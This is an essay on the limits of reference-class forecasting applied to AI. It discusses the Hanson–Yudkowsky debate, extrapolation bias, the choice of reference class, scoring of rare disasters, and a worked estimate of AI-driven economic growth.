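Neither man's forecasts settle the dispute. According to AI Impacts, Hanson thought AI was probably at least a century away and that the current boom didn't look different from earlier ones from the outside. That forecast now looks poor, since AI already speeds up research at a leading AI company. But Yudkowsky predicted a sudden takeoff driven by a single project, and that hasn't happened.

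Hanson has also drawn different conclusions from the same precedents. In 2008 he inferred from past growth transitions that the next one would take a few years at most. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he named AI as the most likely cause of the next transition and inferred that the transition would take roughly a decade. Either estimate could be right, but a decade would leave far more time to notice and fix problems with AI systems.

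### Why an average can't reach beyond its members

When the target lies beyond all the precedents, their average is biased, as in the earlier example of a project larger than any before it. Hastie and Loader show in *Automatic Kernel Carpentry* that this bias can be substantial even if the average uses only nearby cases. Changing the weights doesn't remove the bias, because an average with positive weights can move towards the nearest precedent but not past it.

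To go further, a forecaster has to give some precedents negative weights, as *Nonparametric estimation of the conditional distribution at regression boundary points* (2017) explains. Suppose a project of size 1 went 20 percent over budget and one of size 2 went 30 percent over. A straight line through them predicts an overrun of 50 percent for a project of size 4. This is three times the larger project's overrun minus twice the smaller one's, so the weights are 3 and −2. If we replaced the negative weight with zero and rescaled the other to 1, the forecast would be 30 percent, the same as the larger project's overrun.

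The variance of the straight-line forecast is (9 + 4)s², or thirteen times that of a single precedent. If the straight line is correct, copying the larger project has an offset of 20 points and an error of 400 + s², so the line does better only if luck typically moves an overrun by less than about 5.8 points. Extrapolation can remove a shared offset, but it greatly magnifies the luck in the precedents. This is a serious drawback when there are only two or three past accelerations in growth to draw a line through.

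The straight line might also be wrong. King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), consider two models that fit the existing data about equally well. If neither model's predictions change by more than L₁ or L₂ per unit of distance, their predictions for a distant case can differ by up to

(L₁ + L₂) × distance from the data.

In King and Zeng's example, a model estimates that an extra year of education raises income by $1,000. The same model implies that 50 extra years would raise it by $50,000, and nothing in the calculation indicates that this is silly. The usual confidence intervals widen with distance from the data, but calculating them requires assuming that the model is correct. The proof sets only an upper limit on how far two models can disagree, so they may still agree about a distant case. If they disagree, existing data can't show which is right. King and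 Zeng conclude that looking for a better model is futile without better data, better theory or a different question.

### Tuning the method on smaller questions

Goodwin and colleagues could compare using five precedents with using twenty-three because they had 21 products to forecast. Forecasters can't make that comparison for a question that will be answered only once, and Roth and Tolbert's procedure for settling disagreements also requires a group of similar cases. Forecasters therefore can't test their choice of k, or how much weight they give the Industrial Revolution, until it is too late for the result to be useful.

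But many smaller questions about AI do get answered, such as what the next model will score on a benchmark, what it will cost to run a year from now, or what share of companies will use it. Over a few years, forecasters could predict hundreds of these results, find out how many precedents gave the most accurate forecasts, and use that number for the big question.

Choosing a method by testing it on small questions assumes that offsets are about as large, relative to luck, in those questions as in the big one. Suppose each small question has one perfectly matched precedent and twenty distant ones, whose shared offset is half the typical size of luck, s. The distant group's expected squared error is 0.25s² + 0.05s², or 0.3s², compared with s² for the close precedent, so the distant group would do much better in the tests. But if the shared offset in the big question is twice the typical size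 of luck, the distant group's error there is 4.05s², and a forecaster guided by hundreds of these tests would still choose it, with about four times the error of the close precedent.

Chance errors on the small questions are also largely shared, as they are among METR's models, so hundreds of answers may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Most of the questions are also about next year, when AI will still be fairly close to existing data. King and Zeng's argument applies here, because a good record near the data can't show which method works far from it.

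A more informative test would use targets that lay outside the range of their own precedents. Hanson's attempt to forecast the twentieth century from data up to 1900 was such a test. Goodwin and colleagues' study was another, because the newer products spread faster than any average of older ones predicted. With several dozen such tests, a forecaster could measure how large the shared offset usually is when people forecast a new technology from earlier ones. That measurement would be more useful than the best k. It would be too low if AI is a bigger departure from the past than electricity or computers were, but it would give forecasters some evidence for a starting value.

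### Choosing the class that gives the wanted answer

Yudkowsky calls the exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis". Hanson puts advanced AI in a class with farming and industry. Kurzweil compares it with the steady improvement of computer chips. A contributor to the forum LessWrong grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky himself would compare it with the origins of life and human intelligence, and would conclude that forecasts of business as usual are far too conservative. Each comparison relies on a real similarity, and whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI belonged in their class.

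A forecaster who chooses among reference classes after seeing their averages can get almost any answer and still appear to be following the data. This choice biases the forecast, and the outcomes in the chosen class don't reveal it. Yudkowsky thinks that people who argue about causes instead can at least check parts of each other's models against evidence, though he admits that they also disagree about which causal model is obviously right.

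Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that the term "outside view" makes this worse. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he lists things he had heard people call an outside view, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both this list and his list of inside views. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses of the term involve a reference class.

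The evidence for the outside view comes largely from reference classes, and Kokotajlo objects that people use the term to give other methods the same authority. Someone who says that AGI is unlikely "on the outside view" may be relying on a dataset or just on a feeling that the idea is weird. He recommends naming the method instead of saying "outside view" or "inside view". A comparison with few cases or weak similarities would then be called an "analogy". He thinks each method is appropriate in some situations.

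One reviewer of the essay replied that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", and nobody treats that as a reason to give them up. This reviewer thought the slogan had tended to make conversations worse, and would have advised people to ask what a speaker means by "outside view". Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another reviewer agreed that the label had made Hanson's growth model sound stronger than it was, but still found it useful to call a search for patterns an "outside view" and a search for mechanisms an "inside view".

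Kokotajlo's advice seems right when a forecaster is defending a particular number. The forecaster doesn't need the term after naming the precedents, their outcomes and the assumed offset, and shouldn't get credit for using it if they can't name these. The reviewers' milder version is probably enough in ordinary conversation.

Luke Muehlhauser accepts that there are many outside views. In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), he advises forecasters to consult several reference classes, weight each by its relevance, and then adjust the result if they know something about the causes at work. To choose a restaurant in an unfamiliar city, for example, you might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and your usual taste in food. If you then eat a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, you should lower your expectations for dinner below the combined forecast. Muehlhauser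 also prefers the phrase "an outside view", because "the outside view" makes one class sound like the only possible choice.

Combining several reference classes makes it harder for a forecaster to get the answer they want by picking a convenient class, although they can still sway the result somewhat through their choice of weights. But combining classes can't remove a bias that all of them share, so the forecaster has to rely on the final adjustment to correct it.

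Muehlhauser's example of a successful adjustment is the speed of individual computer processors, which had risen for decades until the trend broke in 2004. He says that people who understood heat and power consumption could see this coming. Commenters suspected hindsight, and a researcher later checked the semiconductor industry's technology roadmaps. The roadmaps had identified the physical obstacles and roughly when they would become serious. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted a stall rather than just warned that one was possible. The roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 also contained speed targets that turned out to be far too high, so even specialists who knew the mechanism had trouble turning it into a forecast.

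### When rare disasters matter most

The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose annual growth has a 98 percent chance of being 2.5 percent and a 2 percent chance of being 30 percent. The average is 3.05 percent, a rate that nobody expects and that hides the possibility a government would most want to prepare for.

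Forecasting the probability of the extreme event helps, but the choice of score still matters. Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 2 percent and a forecaster says 0.1 percent. The forecaster's expected squared error is only about 2 percent worse than that of the correct forecast. Under the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, the same forecast is about 42 percent worse. Both are proper scoring rules, but tuning a method on squared error does little to improve its small probabilities. These errors can change decisions. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss is worth taking if the disaster's probability is above 1 percent, so the correct forecast favours the precaution and the forecast of 0.1 percent does not.

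A forecaster can also account for one kind of error being worse than the other. If underestimating by a point does four times as much harm as overestimating by a point, the best single forecast is the 80th percentile of the possible outcomes. When the uncertainty is large, this is well above their average, so the variance affects the forecast itself as well as its expected error.

Distant cases help in estimating how often extremes occur, because one close precedent gives almost no information about frequency. If a single precedent passed without disaster, a 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of disasters runs from zero to 95 percent. With 30 independent precedents and no disasters, the upper end falls to about 10 percent, and with about 300 it falls to 1 percent. Someone who wants to show from historical frequency alone that a new technology's risk of disaster is below 1 percent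 therefore needs a very broad class of precedents.

But such a count applies to AI only if AI is no more likely to cause a disaster than the technologies in the class. If AI can cause harm in ways that none of them could, their safe record gives little reassurance. Distant cases also can't show how bad the worst outcome could be, unless the forecaster assumes that the pattern of past losses continues beyond the largest on record. The vague part of a robust prior allows for unprecedented outcomes, but the forecaster has to assume its weight and width too.

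Yudkowsky's last complaint about reference classes is that Hanson's forecasts for the next growth mode are more specific than anyone's knowledge justifies, though he concedes that this sounds like saying "I don't know, so you can't know either". The wide prediction intervals from Hanson's two or three ratios support his complaint. A forecaster who cares about extremes should keep the whole range of outcomes from a class, since averaging them discards the extremes.

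### A calculation for economic growth

The target is annual growth in rich countries once AI has spread through the economy, expressed as a multiple of today's 2 percent. The Industrial Revolution is the close precedent, and general-purpose technologies are the distant class. Using logarithms makes a doubling and a halving count as equally large errors and prevents one enormous multiple from dominating the average.

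For the Industrial Revolution, the calculation uses Hanson's later figures, as quoted by Yudkowsky. The farming economy doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy every 58 years at first, so growth became about 15 times as fast. For the distant class, the calculation uses the average of about 0.6 percentage points from steam, electricity, robots and broadband. Several of the other numbers are judgments.

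| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without AI | 2 percent a year | Rich countries today |
| Effect of the Industrial Revolution | 15 times | 860 years divided by 58 |
| Luck in that effect | A factor of 3 either way | Judgment |
| Its offset from AI | A factor of 2 either way | Judgment |
| Average effect of the distant class | 1.3 times | 2.6 percent divided by 2 percent |
| Luck in that average | A factor of 1.06 either way | Scatter of the four technologies |
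| Luck in AI's own effect | A factor of 3 either way | Same as for the Industrial Revolution |

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed on the log scale, and that each offset is equally likely to be upward or downward.

The error variance of the close precedent is the square of the natural logarithm of 3 plus the square of the natural logarithm of 2, which is 1.21 + 0.48 = 1.69. For the distant class it is B² + 0.003, where B is the logarithm of the shared offset. With inverse-variance weights, the weight on the Industrial Revolution is

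(B² + 0.003) / (B² + 0.003 + 1.69).

This passes one half when B reaches about 1.30, or a factor of about 3.7. So the Industrial Revolution deserves more weight than the general-purpose technologies if estimates based on those technologies are typically off by more than that factor for AI's effect on the growth rate.

| Shared offset of the distant class | Weight on the Industrial Revolution | Forecast growth per year | Chance of growth above 30 percent |
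|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.09 | 3.2% | 3% |
| Factor of 2 | 0.22 | 4.5% | 7% |
| Factor of 3 | 0.42 | 7.2% | 15% |
| Factor of 3.7 | 0.50 | 8.9% | 20% |
| Factor of 5 | 0.61 | 11.4% | 26% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.76 | 16.6% | 35% |

Moll and Imas reach their baseline of 4–5 percent by other means, but on these assumptions it corresponds to a shared offset of about a factor of 2. The forecasts of 10–15 percent that they collect correspond to factors of roughly 4 to 8. Two forecasters who disagree about these growth rates could therefore argue about how far off a forecast for AI is likely to be if it is based on earlier technologies. If AI is mainly a tool that people and companies have to adopt, a factor of 2 seems high. If it can do most of the work of inventing, a factor of 5 is easier to defend.

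In that case, though, the forecaster has reason to expect an upward offset and should correct for it before weighting the estimates. Suppose AI will probably raise the growth rate to twice what the distant class suggests, with a factor of 2 uncertainty remaining. The distant estimate then becomes 5.2 percent, and the combined forecast rises from 4.5 to 7.7 percent. The Industrial Revolution may need a downward correction, because people single it out for its large effect.

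The break-even point depends on how much of the Industrial Revolution's pace was luck. If luck typically changed the pace by a factor of 2, the weight passes one half at a shared offset of 2.7, compared with 5.8 if the factor was 5. Nobody can estimate the typical effect of luck from one event.

How we read the precedent matters at least as much. If we divide 860 years by the more recent doubling time of 15 years, growth became 57 times as fast, and the forecast with equal weights is about 17 percent. If we instead use British growth, which only roughly tripled over half a century, we get about 4 percent. Clancy's alternative reading, based on year-to-year swings, gives 2.8 percent, which is so close to the distant class's 2.6 percent that the weights hardly matter.

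The best forecast also depends on how error is measured. With equal weights, the forecast of about 9 percent a year minimises squared error on the logarithmic scale. The forecast that minimises squared error in percentage points is the average of the same distribution, about 25 percent a year, which is higher because of a small chance of extremely fast growth.

The chance of extreme growth is the least reliable estimate. With a shared offset of a factor of 1.5, the table gives a 3 percent chance of growth above 30 percent. Most of that 3 percent comes from assuming that luck could change AI's effect as much as it changed the Industrial Revolution's. If luck changes AI's effect only as much as it changed the effects of the four general-purpose technologies, the chance is practically zero.
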